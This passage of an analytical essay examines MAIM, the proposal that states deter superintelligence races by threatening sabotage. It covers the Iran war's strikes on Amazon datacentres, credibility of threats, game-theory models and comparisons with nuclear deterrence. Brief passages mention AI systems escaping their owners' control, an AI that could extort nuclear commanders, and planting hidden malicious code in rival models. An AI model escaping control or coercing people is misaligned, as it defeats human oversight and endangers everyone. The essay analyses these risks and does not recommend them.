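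It is hard to say whether attackers or defenders will gain more. The AISI result makes it likely that attackers have the advantage against most organisations at the end of 2026, because most organisations have not yet used such models to check their own defences. A leading AI company could check its defences with a new model before releasing it to anyone else. If defenders gain the advantage, a state that wants to stop a rival will be able to threaten only missile strikes.

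### What happened when missiles and drones hit datacentres

The Iran war also provided some evidence about that option. In March 2026, early in the war, Iranian drones struck Amazon's commercial datacentres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Six months later, Haranas (2026) reported in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that Amazon still could not restore them all. The company could not restore data held in Bahrain, where damage to several zones had effectively taken its operation offline, or data that customers kept only in one of its three Emirati zones. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reported that Amazon gave no timeline for recovery.

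These strikes are the best evidence yet that an attack can put a large datacentre out of use for a long time. The attackers used only drones, which are slower and cheaper than the hypersonic missiles that worry Hendrycks and colleagues. The strikes set Amazon back at least six months, compared with two months for each act of sabotage in the worked example above.

In July, Iranian state media claimed that cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's Bahrain site. But Amazon had shifted its operations elsewhere in early April, according to Morales (2026) in *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles*, so if the claim was true, Iran destroyed a site that had been out of use for three months. Customers with copies of their data outside the damaged sites could carry on. Similarly, an AI developer that stores copies of its models far from its main datacentre would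 still have them if that datacentre were destroyed.

An AI project would be harder to move than the workloads of Amazon's customers were. A shop's website can run on a few spare machines in another country, while a frontier training run needs a huge number of chips working closely together, and few other sites could host it. The same strike would therefore probably hurt a frontier developer more, at least while such sites remain rare. But Amazon may have preferred not to rebuild within range of Iranian weapons during a war. A government that thought its survival depended on the project would try much harder to keep it going, and would be quicker to take over other companies' datacentres.

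### Going underground

Tom's Hardware reported that the Emirates considered underground datacentres in response to the strikes. Hendrycks and colleagues think this would be a poor way to protect a bid for superintelligence. They estimate that building underground could take three to five times as long as building above ground and push total spending into the hundreds of billions of dollars, some of which would otherwise have bought chips. Cooling the world's largest supercomputer underground would be a hard engineering problem, and expanding the site would be prohibitively difficult if the project later needed ten times as many chips. Hackers and disloyal employees could still attack the project, and a rival would have years to sabotage the construction.

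If an ordinary datacentre takes two years to build, a buried one would take six to ten. A state that started digging in December 2026 would finish between 2032 and 2036, too late for a government that expects a recursion in 2028. A rival could also see the excavation and threaten to attack it, as the commenter under Wildeford and Delaney's essay suggested, long before there was anything inside to protect.

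The objection that a rival could bury its data centers is a weak one against MAIM for the next few years, but it gets stronger the longer sabotage works. While attacks delay its project, the rival can dig, spread its chips over more sites and repair its software. After an attack that delays a project by two years, later attacks may not be able to delay it as much. The two years are useful to the attacker only if it has a plan for them.

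## Would the threat be believed, and would it change a rival's choice?

A government that could set a rival's project back by two years might not dare to. The last three conditions on MIRI's checklist address this problem: the rival must believe that the deterrer would really act, the threat must outweigh what the rival hopes to gain, and the rival must consider both possible losses and gains when it decides.

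### Who deters the saboteur?

Wildeford and Delaney think the biggest weakness of a threat to sabotage is that the victim can threaten to retaliate. China would have to consider how the US would respond to losing a datacentre. Wildeford and Delaney read the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review to mean that the US might respond to a severe cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so China's leaders could prefer to risk American domination rather than a nuclear attack.

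The review reserved nuclear weapons for "extreme circumstances", which could include "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks" on civilian infrastructure. A cyberattack that blacked out several American states might well qualify, but one that ruined a training run at a single company almost certainly would not. The nuclear threat therefore applies mainly to the upper steps of the escalation ladder. But Delaney points out that AI infrastructure is closely tied to economic and military power, so Washington might see an attack on it as more serious than Beijing intended.

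The US could reduce this uncertainty by announcing what it would do. *AI Security Priorities*, a research and policy agenda published in July 2026, still called the lack of such a policy "a significant gap in U.S. strategy". It proposes a detailed, largely classified plan for officials and a short, deliberately less specific public statement. The agenda's examples of responses are economic sanctions and diplomatic consequences. A Chinese leader who expected only those would have much less to fear than Wildeford and Delaney suggest.

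Other arguments suggest that a frightened state would act. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a rival might expect a limited attack not to escalate, because the US would also want to avoid nuclear war and so might not retaliate with nuclear weapons. If the attack eliminated the American lead, the rival might prefer the remaining danger to permanent insecurity. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the US going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's "ostensibly harmless activity". But they note that the US risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think a state would be especially likely to take such a risk if a rival's AIs were evidently improving themselves rapidly.

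In one respect, a threat to sabotage is easier to believe than MAD's threat of nuclear retaliation. A president whose cities have already been destroyed gains nothing by destroying the enemy's, and strategists spent decades worrying about whether anyone would give that order. A saboteur does gain something, by slowing or stopping the rival's project. Hendrycks and Khoja make the related point that MAIM does not depend on retaliation. However, a missile strike on a datacentre would start a war rather than respond to one, as nuclear retaliation does.

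A deterrer can try to make its threat more believable by committing to it publicly, so that backing down would damage its reputation. International relations scholars call this tying hands. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines it as a way for the US to promise not to use powerful AI to crush other countries, and doubts that ordinary reputational damage would be enough to hold a country to its promise when breaking it could bring dominance. The same doubt applies to threats, because a leader would probably accept embarrassment over risking the loss of a city to retaliation. China's threats may be especially hard to believe, since Delaney notes that many of its past "final warnings" came to nothing. The US might therefore mistake a sincere threat for a bluff until China carried out smaller attacks.

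Writers differ greatly on how likely preventive conflict over AI is. Of those Patell and Guest cite, Hendrycks and colleagues think it most likely, and Zachary Burdette's team at RAND thinks it least likely.

### Promising massive retaliation

Wildeford and Delaney describe a counter-strategy that combines a promise of massive retaliation with hardening and concealment, and would exploit China's fear. They call it risky, but don't think it is obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed red lines. It would also keep open the possibility of a decisive American victory.

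Retaliation and hardening reinforce each other in deterring an attack, as an invented example shows. Suppose Beijing rates an American monopoly as a loss of 100 and gives the American project a 50% chance of producing one. An attack with a 50% chance of stopping the project would reduce Beijing's expected loss by 25. If retaliation would mean a loss of 200, attacking is worthwhile only if the chance of retaliation is below 12.5%. If hardening cuts the attack's chance of success to 20%, the attack reduces Beijing's expected loss by only 10, and a 5% chance of retaliation would cancel that out.

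So the American promise could work even if Beijing doubted that a president would start a major war over damaged computers. But it would work badly against a government that feared something worse than a monopoly. If Beijing thought the American project might kill everyone and rated that as a loss of 1,000, the original attack would reduce its expected loss by 250, and it would attack even if retaliation were certain.

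### If the programme is lost either way

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND objected in 2025, in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, that a rival might continue its AI programme even if it believed the threat. They wrote that a state that gives up its programme bears "essentially the same costs as being the victim of a MAIM attack". Since it loses the programme either way, it may as well try.

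The objection is easier to assess as a calculation. A state that races has some chance, p, of success if its rivals leave it alone. Sabotage stops the project with probability s. The prize is worth G. Racing also has a cost, C, that the state would save by holding back, and the state faces a chance, a, of an attack that brings an added punishment, K, beyond the loss of the project. Counting restraint as zero, racing pays when

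p(1 − s)G > C + aK

Suppose that p is 0.5, G is 100 and C is 5, and that there is no added punishment. Without sabotage, the project has an expected value of 50. If sabotage works 80% of the time, that falls to 10, which is still more than the 5 the state would save by holding back. Racing stops being worthwhile only when sabotage works more than 90% of the time.

The figures below are made up for illustration. In every row, the project has a 50% chance of success if left alone, and any punishment is certain.

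| Case | Prize | Cost saved by restraint | Added punishment | Sabotage must work more often than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of the project only | 100 | 5 | 0 | 90% |
| Punishment added | 100 | 5 | 20 | 50% |
| The RAND case | 100 | 0 | 0 | No chance below 100% is enough |
| Prize ten times larger | 1,000 | 5 | 0 | 99% |
| Prize ten times larger, punishment added | 1,000 | 5 | 20 | 95% |

The last two rows show a tension within *Superintelligence Strategy*. Hendrycks and colleagues say that rivals would resort to sabotage because superintelligence might bring total dominance, but the same belief gives a state more reason to gamble on getting it. In the MIRI essay, Abecassis concludes that merely delaying superintelligence would not deter a highly motivated state, and that MAIM would need to threaten assets beyond the AI project. Such threats would return MAIM to deterrence by punishment,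 which carries a greater risk of escalation.

However, the RAND objection is too strong if the red line is narrow. A state that gives up only fully autonomous research keeps its chips, staff and commercial AI services. An attack that destroyed the datacentre would take away the chips and services. Suppose these were worth 20 to the state, which would lose them only if the attack succeeded. With no other losses, sabotage would have to work more than about 71% of the time, rather than always, to make racing a bad bet. The objection is stronger against MIRI's own proposal, which would have states give up advanced AI altogether, because a state that complied would have less left to lose. It is also stronger when the threat is covert tampering that spoils a model but leaves the hardware intact.

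### What a threat can achieve if the rival races anyway

Hendrycks and Khoja answer the RAND objection with the same argument they give for escalating in steps. They say that even a rival that races anyway must pay for protection, has reason to avoid the riskiest methods and reveals its intentions. They also doubt that any state would pursue dominance regardless of the consequences if it expected a strong response.

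The expense of protection is the weakest of these points, because a state only pays for protection if it expects to benefit. Suppose sabotage of the project in the table's first row would work 80% of the time, so that racing is worth 10 and costs 5. If spending another 10 on hardening cut sabotage's success rate to 50%, racing would be worth 25 and cost 15, and the state's net gain would double from 5 to 10. Hardening would have to cost at least 20 in total to make the race pointless, and until then it would make the rival's sabotage less effective.

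Exposure matters only if somebody acts on it. A state that already expects others to consider it hostile loses little by confirming their suspicions. If exposure leads to sanctions, a hostile alliance or war, these count as added punishment, but a rival can't tell from the phrase "sober next steps" how severe they would be.

Their best answer to the RAND objection is that a threat can change *how* a rival pursues superintelligence. Suppose a recursion has a 50% chance of winning a prize worth 100 but attracts sabotage that works 80% of the time, while slower research under human direction has a 20% chance and attracts no sabotage. If the two cost the same, the slower method is worth 20 and the recursion only 10. The state therefore chooses the slower method, though it has not given up on superintelligence. This works only if rivals leave the slower method alone and can tell the two apart.

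Delaney suggests another way to lower the value of racing. China could insert hidden malicious code into American models, or simply claim that it had. If American officials could no longer trust their own AI in sensitive military uses, a successful project would be worth less to them. The claim would be easy to make and hard to disprove, although American engineers would presumably demand some evidence before abandoning a model.

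One of the RAND critics has since proposed almost the opposite of keeping AI projects vulnerable. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want to deter conflict by making the AI ecosystem more resilient, drawing on developments that steadied the Cold War nuclear rivalry. Resilience lowers the chance that sabotage works in the calculation above. This weakens the threat that Hendrycks and colleagues rely on, but it also gives a would-be attacker less reason to strike.

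### Would a government do the sum?

Governments do not usually choose by expected value. In the example where sabotage works 80% of the time, racing is worth twice what it costs but fails nine times out of ten. Abecassis points out that cautious leaders might refuse such odds despite the favourable average, because they dislike the near-certainty of wasting a huge investment or provoking a crisis. Such caution makes deterrence more likely to work than the table suggests.

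Fear can have the opposite effect. Leaders who believe they will otherwise fall permanently behind may see a 10% chance as better than none. Abecassis thinks neither country is satisfied enough with its present position to accept inferiority. Uncertainty about how fast AI will advance, what sabotage would achieve and how great the danger of losing control is could make leaders cautious. It could also lead them to assume the worst about their rival and take risks to escape it.

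In the US, the people who decide whether to race may also not be the people China threatens. A company will weigh its own investment and profits, while an attack on ports or the power grid would mostly hurt others. Delaney expects the US government to take more control if Chinese attacks begin, but deterrence is supposed to work before then. Beijing, however, might not distinguish between US companies and the US government. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. The military researchers consistently treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

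Even a president who wanted to back down would have to explain it at home. Wildeford and Delaney warn that opponents could portray a negotiated slowdown as giving in to blackmail. Delaney suggests the government could say it was slowing down over its own safety concerns. That would be easier if China had made its threat in private. A public threat would be more believable, because Beijing would lose face by abandoning it, but it would also be more humiliating to obey.

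### Why a worse disaster might not slow the race

The calculation so far treats the rival's behaviour as fixed. In game-theory models, both states choose at once, and three recent analyses differ widely on whether they would hold back.

The most pessimistic model is in Tan (2026), *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, first circulated in December 2025. In it, two states are close to AGI, and each can deploy it or wait. The first to deploy takes nearly the whole prize if the AI is safe. If it isn't, both states suffer the same catastrophe. Safety research takes time, so early deployment is more dangerous.

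Let V be the value of the prize, π the chance that the AI is safe, D the cost of the catastrophe to each state and I the cost of the investment. If nothing is left for the loser, the two states can expect:

- πV − (1 − π)D − I for the state that deploys first
- −(1 − π)D for the state that waits

The catastrophe term is the same in both lines, so it cancels out. A state does better by deploying first whenever πV is greater than I, however bad the catastrophe would be.

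For example, suppose the prize is worth 100, the chance of safety is 50%, the catastrophe is a loss of 200 and the investment is 10. The state that deploys first can expect to lose 60, and the one that waits 100. Both would be better off if nobody deployed, yet each would rather go first than wait. Tan calls this the "suicide region". If the catastrophe is twice as bad, the expected losses become 160 and 200, and going first is still better by 40.

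Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff. A country that does not launch its missiles normally survives, so waiting has an expected loss of about zero. With the same numbers, a first strike has an expected loss of 60, and a more destructive war would make striking even less attractive. Fear of catastrophe therefore restrains the nuclear powers but not the two states in Tan's AI race.

Fear can even speed up the race if each state thinks its own AI is safer. Suppose each state thinks its own system has a 60% chance of being safe and its rival's has only a 40% chance. The expected loss is then 30 from deploying first and 120 from waiting. The advantage of going first has grown from 40 to 90, mostly because each state wants to protect the world from its rival's mistakes.

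The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, published a version of the argument for policymakers that calls for abandoning "the comforting delusion that deterrence will save us". In the model, fear of a shared catastrophe fails to deter. This does not support the same conclusion about MAIM, because the model's states can only deploy or wait and so cannot threaten to sabotage each other.

The result also depends on the assumption that if one state waits, the other will deploy. Tan defends this by saying the race is already under way. An earlier RAND model by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon, which Tan summarises, covers states that have not yet begun to race. In that model, mutual restraint can last if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first.

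### When restraint needs only a little trust

Katzke and Futerman assume that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about survival. Supporters of a race tend to accept these assumptions, but Katzke and Futerman argue that they make racing self-defeating. A race could provoke war, an AI strong enough to defeat any army would be catastrophic if it escaped control, and even a controlled one would give a few people enough power to end American democracy.

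They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back as long as the other does too. It is not a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

In Katzke and Futerman's example, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. According to their text, a state that races alone gets 2 and its rival gets 0. (Their printed table swaps the 2 and the 0, which would make holding back the better choice in every case.) With the payoffs in the text, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same. This is why they think verification could be "far from perfect" and still work.

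The low figure comes from rating mutual restraint so highly. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, each state would need to be more than 50% confident in the other. If it were worth less than the 2 that a lone racer gets, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma, and no amount of confidence would be enough. So the argument will not persuade a government that expects to win safely and would rather win than share power.

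Katzke and Futerman also show how distrust could lead a rational state to race. Suppose the US thinks that if it races, it has a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence. If it holds back, it thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build one, with results just as bad for the US. The US will then race, although doing so endangers everyone.

### When a moratorium serves both states

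In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) worked out how bad losing control would have to be for self-interested states to pause. In their model, a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers. A state that pauses takes every precaution and can still win, but it is less likely to beat a rival that races.

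They measure the cost of a catastrophe against the benefit of winning safely, so a cost of 2 means that the catastrophe is twice as bad as winning is good. Putting two equally capable states into their formulas gives these thresholds:

| Conditions | A state pauses if its rival pauses, when a catastrophe costs at least | A state pauses even if its rival races, when a catastrophe costs at least |
|---|---|---|
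| Winner takes all, little uncertainty about the technology | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, more uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Loser keeps 30% of the benefit, little uncertainty | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Both states race below the first threshold, and both pause above the second even if they don't trust each other. Between the two, they face Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma, where each will pause only if it expects the other to. Uncertainty helps because a state that cuts corners on safety can be less confident of pulling ahead.

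The results change when one state is well ahead. Suppose the leader would win 95% of the time if both paused. With winner-takes-all stakes and little uncertainty, the leader will pause whatever its rival does. But racing raises the trailing state's chance of winning from 5% to about 19%, so it will race unless it thinks a catastrophe is almost four times as bad as winning is good. The leader would then need to deter the trailing state, whereas most discussions of MAIM expect the trailing state to threaten the leader.

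Roussel and colleagues think a moratorium may be closer to serving states' interests than people commonly assume, because concern about losing control is growing. They cite open letters from AI researchers, American opinion polls and the creation of government safety institutes. This is reasonable evidence that more people are worried, but much of it comes from the US and its allies, so it shows little about how China's leaders would weigh a catastrophe against losing to the US.

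### What happens when one state waits?

The three analyses differ mainly in what they assume happens when a state holds back. Tan assumes that its rival deploys anyway and the danger is just as great, so waiting achieves nothing. Katzke and Futerman assume that the rival may hold back too, in which case both avoid the danger. Roussel and colleagues assume that the state that pauses may still win later with a safe system. This last assumption is generous, because the pause would have to be long enough to make superintelligence safe. Someone who doubts that it would be will expect less from a moratorium, but won't necessarily think a race would turn out better.

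None of the three games includes sabotage, the option that MAIM would add. In Tan's example, the state that waits can expect to lose 100, and the one that deploys first can expect to lose 60. Suppose a state could also attack its rival's project before deployment, and that a successful attack would leave both states with no gain or loss. If the attack had no other drawbacks, it would be better than deploying first as long as it worked more than 40% of the time. A state that feared losing the race would then have an alternative to rushing out an unsafe AI.

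Retaliation could remove that alternative. If retaliation reduced the attacker's payoff by 30, an attack would have to work more than 70% of the time to be better than deploying first. If it reduced the payoff by 60, even an attack that was certain to work would be no better than deploying first. An American promise of massive retaliation might therefore protect American datacentres and, in doing so, push China to deploy sooner.

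## Would mutual threats of sabotage make war less likely or more likely?

For more than 75 years, rival nuclear powers have threatened one another with retaliation, and none has used a nuclear weapon against another. Hendrycks and colleagues hope the threat of sabotage can similarly restrain the race for superintelligence. Their critics doubt it, mainly because AI seems to lack the features of nuclear weapons that made it safe to wait instead of striking first.

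### MAIM and MAD compared

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear retaliation close to certain and check whether MAIM has each one. They think it lacks four (a clear trigger, visibility, attribution and shared understanding) and are unsure about the other three.

| Feature | Nuclear standoff (MAD) | AI standoff (MAIM) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The launch of nuclear weapons | Some amount of AI progress, which builds up gradually |
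| Visibility | Sensors show missiles in time to respond | Rivals may not see a project, or may misjudge how dangerous it is |
| Attribution | The target knows who fired | Saboteurs can hide or imitate another country |
| Survival of the means to respond | Enough weapons survive a first strike | Unclear, because nobody knows what future AI attacks could break |
| Certainty of effect | Retaliation devastates the attacker | Sabotage may fail, or the victim may rebuild |
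| Control of the weapon | Warheads do nothing until people launch them | An AI system might escape its owners |
| Shared understanding | Each side knows all of the above | Governments do not yet think in these terms |

MAD and MAIM aren't quite parallel, because in MAD both the trigger and the response are attacks, while in MAIM the trigger is a research project. A state that wants to sabotage a project already knows whose project it is, but the victim may not know who sabotaged it.

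This makes attribution more important for keeping the peace than for deterring a race. Suppose Russia corrupted an American training run and left traces that pointed to China. The US might then retaliate against a country that had done nothing. Cold War strategists used the term "catalytic war" for a war between two countries that a third party sets off. Wildeford and Delaney warn that advanced AI could copy another country's coding style and communication patterns, which would make such a deception easier.

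They also note that MAD's clear trigger applies only between recognised nuclear powers. For other countries, building a bomb is the red line. MAIM is closer to the second case, except that the US and China could both answer an attack with nuclear weapons.

### Does MAIM turn MAD upside down?

Mazarr makes the most basic objection: "MAIM inverts the true logic of Cold War MAD." In Mazarr's account, the nuclear peace held because neither side could gain by striking first. Each had forces that would survive an attack, so neither had to act on a suspicion. If radar showed incoming missiles, a president could wait to find out whether the attack was real and still retaliate with submarines if it was.

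A government that relies on MAIM has less room to wait than one that relies on MAD, where a threat succeeds if nobody acts. Waiting may let the rival finish its project, so the government has to act before then, when its only evidence may be an intelligence report about who is choosing the experiments.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics are judging MAIM by the wrong standard, since it works by preemption and needs neither retaliation nor attribution. They add that MAD has survived several strains on its assumptions. Mazarr partly agrees about the history. He accepts that both superpowers experimented with weapons suited to a first strike, though their leaders understood that using them would be futile.

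The reply is right about how MAIM is supposed to deter, but it gives up much of the comfort of the comparison with MAD. In the Cold War, secure retaliation discouraged attacks and also let a frightened government do nothing. If MAIM doesn't rely on retaliation, it needs something else to let a frightened government hold back. Hendrycks and Khoja seem to accept that the arrangement is less durable, since they want it to hold off a destabilising project only "for some years", until states can build a deterrence regime they can verify.

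### The hair trigger

The best-known warning about instability comes from Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. They expected each government to watch the other's AI development with near-paranoid intensity, and feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". They start from the problem that it is hard to tell when a rival's project becomes dangerous. If neither side knows when that happens, each has to allow for the possibility that the other thinks it already has.

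Mutual threats of sabotage can lead a government to attack only because it expects an attack. Suppose a state would lose 20 units by attacking first, including losses from retaliation, and 50 if its rival attacked first. If it waits, its expected loss is 50 times the chance that the rival attacks, so attacking looks better once it puts that chance above 40%.

Suppose each government starts out thinking there is a 30% chance that the other will attack, so both wait. Washington then puts its cyber units on alert as a precaution. Beijing notices and raises its estimate to 45%, which is enough to make an attack look worthwhile. American officials can work this out, so they raise their own estimate too. Both sides move closer to attacking, although neither wanted to.

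Secure nuclear forces stop this process. If each side would lose 100 whether it struck first or was struck first, attacking is never better than waiting, however nervous the two sides become.

But suffering the first attack on an AI project may not be much worse than making it. A missile that destroys a datacentre leaves the victim's missiles intact, so in this respect MAIM does allow a second strike. Suppose both countries are six months from superintelligence, and a successful strike delays a project by 12 months. If China strikes first, the American project will need 18 months. The US can then strike the Chinese project, which will also need 18. China will have started a war without gaining a lead.

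This protection fails in some cases. Hidden access to a rival's network is easy to lose, so a government that expects the rival to tighten security may want to use the access while it still works. A state that is a week from building superintelligence may also finish before anyone can retaliate for its attack. Mazarr describes the advantage of finishing first as a kind of veto, since a state with superintelligence could stop the other side from carrying out its threat.

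The trailing state may also welcome mutual sabotage. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller argues that a country losing the race might accept a deal in which it "trades its rook for an opponent's queen". If China expected to lose to the US anyway, a threat to destroy Chinese datacentres in return would not do much to deter it from sabotaging US AI projects.

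The RAND warning is probably right that states would be nervous, but less right about why. The fear that a rival is about to finish building superintelligence seems more dangerous than the fear of an attack on one's own datacentres. Better protection for the datacentres would relieve only the fear of attack.

### Which dangers would exist without MAIM?

Hendrycks and Khoja respond to the RAND warning as they did to Arnold's worries about poor visibility, by arguing that any race for superintelligence carries the danger. They write that "escalation is unavoidable" if states are rational and do not cooperate. Katzke and Futerman had listed great-power conflict among the risks of such a race before anyone proposed MAIM.

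*Against racing to AGI* describes several ways advanced AI could also strain nuclear deterrence. Autonomous weapons could attack a country's nuclear command system very quickly, and better surveillance could reveal where its missiles are. A nuclear power that feared this would have to take ambiguous warnings more seriously, and a race would leave governments less time to calm a crisis or negotiate. These risks would exist even if no one planned to sabotage an AI project.

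Rendall and colleagues add that AI capabilities are hard to compare. In the Cold War, each superpower could compare its own bombers and missiles with the other's, but tests of AI systems are imprecise and often misleading. Two governments may therefore each conclude that they are ahead and enter a confrontation expecting to win. Weaker states that are losing ground may also be tempted to let machines decide when to launch nuclear weapons, for which the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent.

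Even so, planning openly for sabotage would add risks. A government has to prepare before it can threaten sabotage, and the preparations can look like the start of a war. An engineer who finds malicious code in a power network can't tell whether it is there to shut down a datacentre or to black out a city during an invasion. The more systematically two countries prepare, the more often they will make such discoveries.

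The policy also depends on leaders believing that superintelligence would be decisive. Mueller, however, advises the leading country not to oversell the military and coercive potential of AI, because an insecure rival may act on what it hears. Hendrycks and Khoja write that a bid for dominance through superintelligence "can be considered an act of war". If that message persuades Beijing, China may become more willing to deter an American project, but also to attack one.

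Delay may also be harmful. Sarah Kreps, who wrote another chapter of the Perry World House volume, argues that the most dangerous time is a long and ambiguous period before AGI, when states misjudge one another's abilities. If she is right, a faster and more open race might be safer, and sabotage that slows AI development would prolong the danger. Miles Brundage, in the same volume, thinks speed is the problem, because competition drives developers to neglect safety and security. Brundage's argument seems stronger, since companies in a hurry have little reason to become more transparent. But sabotage would also tend to make them secretive, so it could create the ambiguity that worries Kreps without the openness that might reduce it.

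MAIM also includes measures that should make a conflict easier to contain, namely an escalation ladder that both sides understand, talks about red lines, and inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja describe them as a way to turn "unstructured preemption" into something more stable. How much they help depends on what governments would do otherwise. Agreed rules could keep a small attack from becoming a large one if the US and China are bound to sabotage each other anyway, but if neither would have thought of it, publicising the idea creates the problem that the rules are supposed to manage. The lack of public threats so far fits the second possibility better, though a government could change its mind quickly once it saw a recursion under way.

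### How likely is a preventive attack?

No war has been fought over superintelligence, so research on the question relies on structured argument and historical comparison. The most direct study is Burdette and Demelash's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They drew up a framework of the variables that make preventive war more or less tempting and applied it to three scenarios involving AGI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks. They concluded that the probability of war was low in absolute terms.

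They also found that a state would be relatively more likely to attack to keep its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent another state from gaining one. Their revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion. This fits poorly with MAIM, which assumes that the trailing state would attack the leader before the leader develops AGI. In the more likely case, the leader already has AGI and wants to stop other states from developing it.

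There are plausible reasons for the difference. A trailing state has to act on a forecast about a technology nobody has seen yet, against a rival that can retaliate. A state that already has AGI knows what the technology can do, and may have better weapons and defences because of it. If every country had agreed to leave its datacentres exposed, the winner could use its new advantage to destroy the others' projects and keep its monopoly. The agreement is meant to protect the trailing states, but it helps them only if they can stop the leader before it builds AGI.

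The finding of low risk also depends on what leaders believe. The newsletter Import AI summarised the study as finding that the race makes war more likely "if people believe in powerful AI". It said government advisers must choose between explaining how much AI might change the world, which may make an attack more likely, and saying little in the hope that leaders cope when the time comes. Rendall and colleagues describe the same trade-off. They expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which lowers the risk of preventive war but may also lead governments to ignore the risk of losing control.

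In a chapter of Kreps and colleagues' volume, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AI is unlikely to free any country from the threat of nuclear retaliation, which gives governments a reason to stay calm even if they take AI seriously. To disarm a well-prepared nuclear power, an attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried weapons at almost the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the operation under real conditions. An AI system might estimate the chance of success, but a president would have no way to check the estimate.

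The defender could also respond by adding decoys, keeping bombers in the air, or moving missile submarines into large lakes that enemy submarine-hunters can't reach. A near-perfect missile shield would push the defender towards other means of delivery, such as underwater drones or small bombs that agents smuggle into the attacker's cities. According to Fearon, Russia's nuclear-powered Poseidon torpedo seems to be partly a response to worries about American missile defence.

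Fearon uses North Korea to show how much even a small nuclear arsenal can do. The country has about 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, yet the US can't safely invade it and has had little success using its wealth to coerce the government. Great economic growth from AI would not change this. Fearon writes that a serious conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, than a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win.

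If Fearon is right, an American lead in AI would not put China at America's mercy, so China would have much less reason to bomb datacentres to prevent one. But the argument has two large gaps. Fearon admits that it has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or extort the people who command nuclear weapons. It also doesn't address AI systems that escape control, so a state could accept everything Fearon says about nuclear weapons and still sabotage a rival to prevent such an escape.

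Rendall and colleagues object that a danger can be hard to imagine without being improbable. But they share one of Fearon's main worries. Fearon thinks AI is unlikely to prompt a leader to plan a nuclear first strike in peacetime, and considers mutual fear in an intense crisis more dangerous. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall and colleagues similarly argue that even unjustified worries about a first strike could make states quick to attack. The "triple risk" is defeat by a rival, war, and loss of control. Like Fearon's chapter, the paper is conceptual and contains no new data.

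Hidden cyberattacks could make war less likely or more likely. Fearon suggests that if each side suspects the other has penetrated its military networks, both may doubt that a complicated operation would work and hesitate to begin one. Sabotage would be most dangerous when the victim suspects nothing, because the victim is then more likely to enter a confrontation already compromised, as Rendall and colleagues warn.

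Such a crisis may be most likely over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and whose status the US and China already dispute. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make a crisis there more likely to turn into war. Mueller points out that in a war over Taiwan, either country might also attack the other's AI industry simply to weaken its opponent. Datacentres that governments had left exposed for the sake of MAIM would be vulnerable to those attacks too.

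### Should AI projects stay vulnerable?

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to agree not to fortify AI projects against one another. They think security should be good enough to stop terrorists and other rogue actors, but need not stop a superpower. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that an opaque and heavily hardened race would "invite panic and uncontrolled escalation". In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, a defender of the paper added that states could disclose how much computing power they have, where it is and what they use it for.

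The distinction between terrorists and superpowers works fairly well for physical attacks, since a fence and armed guards can stop a truck bomb but not a hypersonic missile. It works much less well for hacking, and this problem is growing. In AISI's December test, an AI system broke into a well-secured network for less than $200. If criminals can soon buy skills that only intelligence agencies once had, a network left open to Chinese spies will also be open to many others.

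Deliberate vulnerability is also hard to arrange. Mueller notes that American AI infrastructure is large, often redundant, and mostly privately owned. Making it fragile enough to reassure Beijing would take considerable effort and a political fight. The paper advises building datacentres far from cities, but Mueller mentions that a state could instead place valuable targets near civilians, so that an attacker would expect a much stronger response. That might deter an attack, but many more people would die if deterrence failed.

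The argument for keeping AI projects vulnerable relies on a comparison with missile shields, which the ABM Treaty limited. Mueller questions this comparison because protecting an AI project adds little offensive power and so should not frighten a rival much, whereas a missile shield can make it safer to attack someone else. But if superintelligence would be the decisive weapon, as the paper supposes, a bunker around the project protects the means of attack. People who expect AI to bring a monopoly should therefore worry more about hardening AI projects than people who expect it to bring steady improvements.

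Mazarr belongs to the second group. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes a strategy called Resilient Equilibrium. The US and China would promise not to attack each other's AI progress, and the US would learn as much as possible about Chinese AI and keep investing to avoid falling far behind. Above all, the US would make itself harder to hurt by hiding, dispersing and defending parts of its AI infrastructure, keeping spares, and preparing power networks, emergency services and the public to carry on after an attack or an AI accident.

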